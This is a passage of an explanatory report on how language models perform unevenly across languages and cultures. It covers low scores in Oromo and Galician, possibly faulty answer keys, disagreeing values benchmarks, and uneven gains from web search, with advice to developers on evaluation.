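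The averages also obscure some very low scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 79.7% over all languages but scored 23.3% in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 31.7% in Galician, which is implausibly low for a language so close to Portuguese. Some of the lowest scores may therefore come from faulty questions or answer keys, so developers should have speakers check the lowest-scoring group's questions before redesigning a corpus around its score.

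Romanou and colleagues also looked for questions about regional facts on which the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Overall, 13.6% of the regional questions met this description, but the share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia. On about half of these questions for Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than guessing, possibly because they share a misconception or because the answer keys are wrong. Where the models do lack the knowledge, the developer probably needs to find new text.

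Recent tests of values also show large gaps, but their results differ on which countries models represent badly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) measured how far the answers of four models, including GPT-5.5, were from each country's latest position in the World Values Survey. Among 40 countries, Iran had the smallest average distance (0.09), followed by Brazil. Thailand had the largest (0.40), followed by South Korea (0.35) and Japan (0.34). Japan and South Korea have plenty of text online, so a shortage of text probably doesn't fully explain the gaps.

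*ValueGround* (2026) tested whether models could match a country's values to the right image. Average accuracy across six models ranged from 58.1% for Mexico to 68.8% for the United States. Brazil and Russia were among the five countries with the lowest accuracy, but among the five closest to their survey positions in the other study. A developer who used only one of these tests could direct effort to the wrong country.

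*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no statistically significant change in most of the values that models expressed when the language switched between English and Chinese. The models may express much the same values to speakers of both languages, but a small test can also miss real differences.

Web search fills gaps in models' knowledge unevenly. *MSQA* (2026) gave models search results before they answered factual questions from different cultures. GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Search engines index some local sources poorly, and models don't always use the right information when they get it. Developers should therefore test models for each cultural group with search on and off. Otherwise they could credit a better-balanced corpus for gains that came from search, or assume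 that search has helped Bolivian users because it helped Spanish ones.
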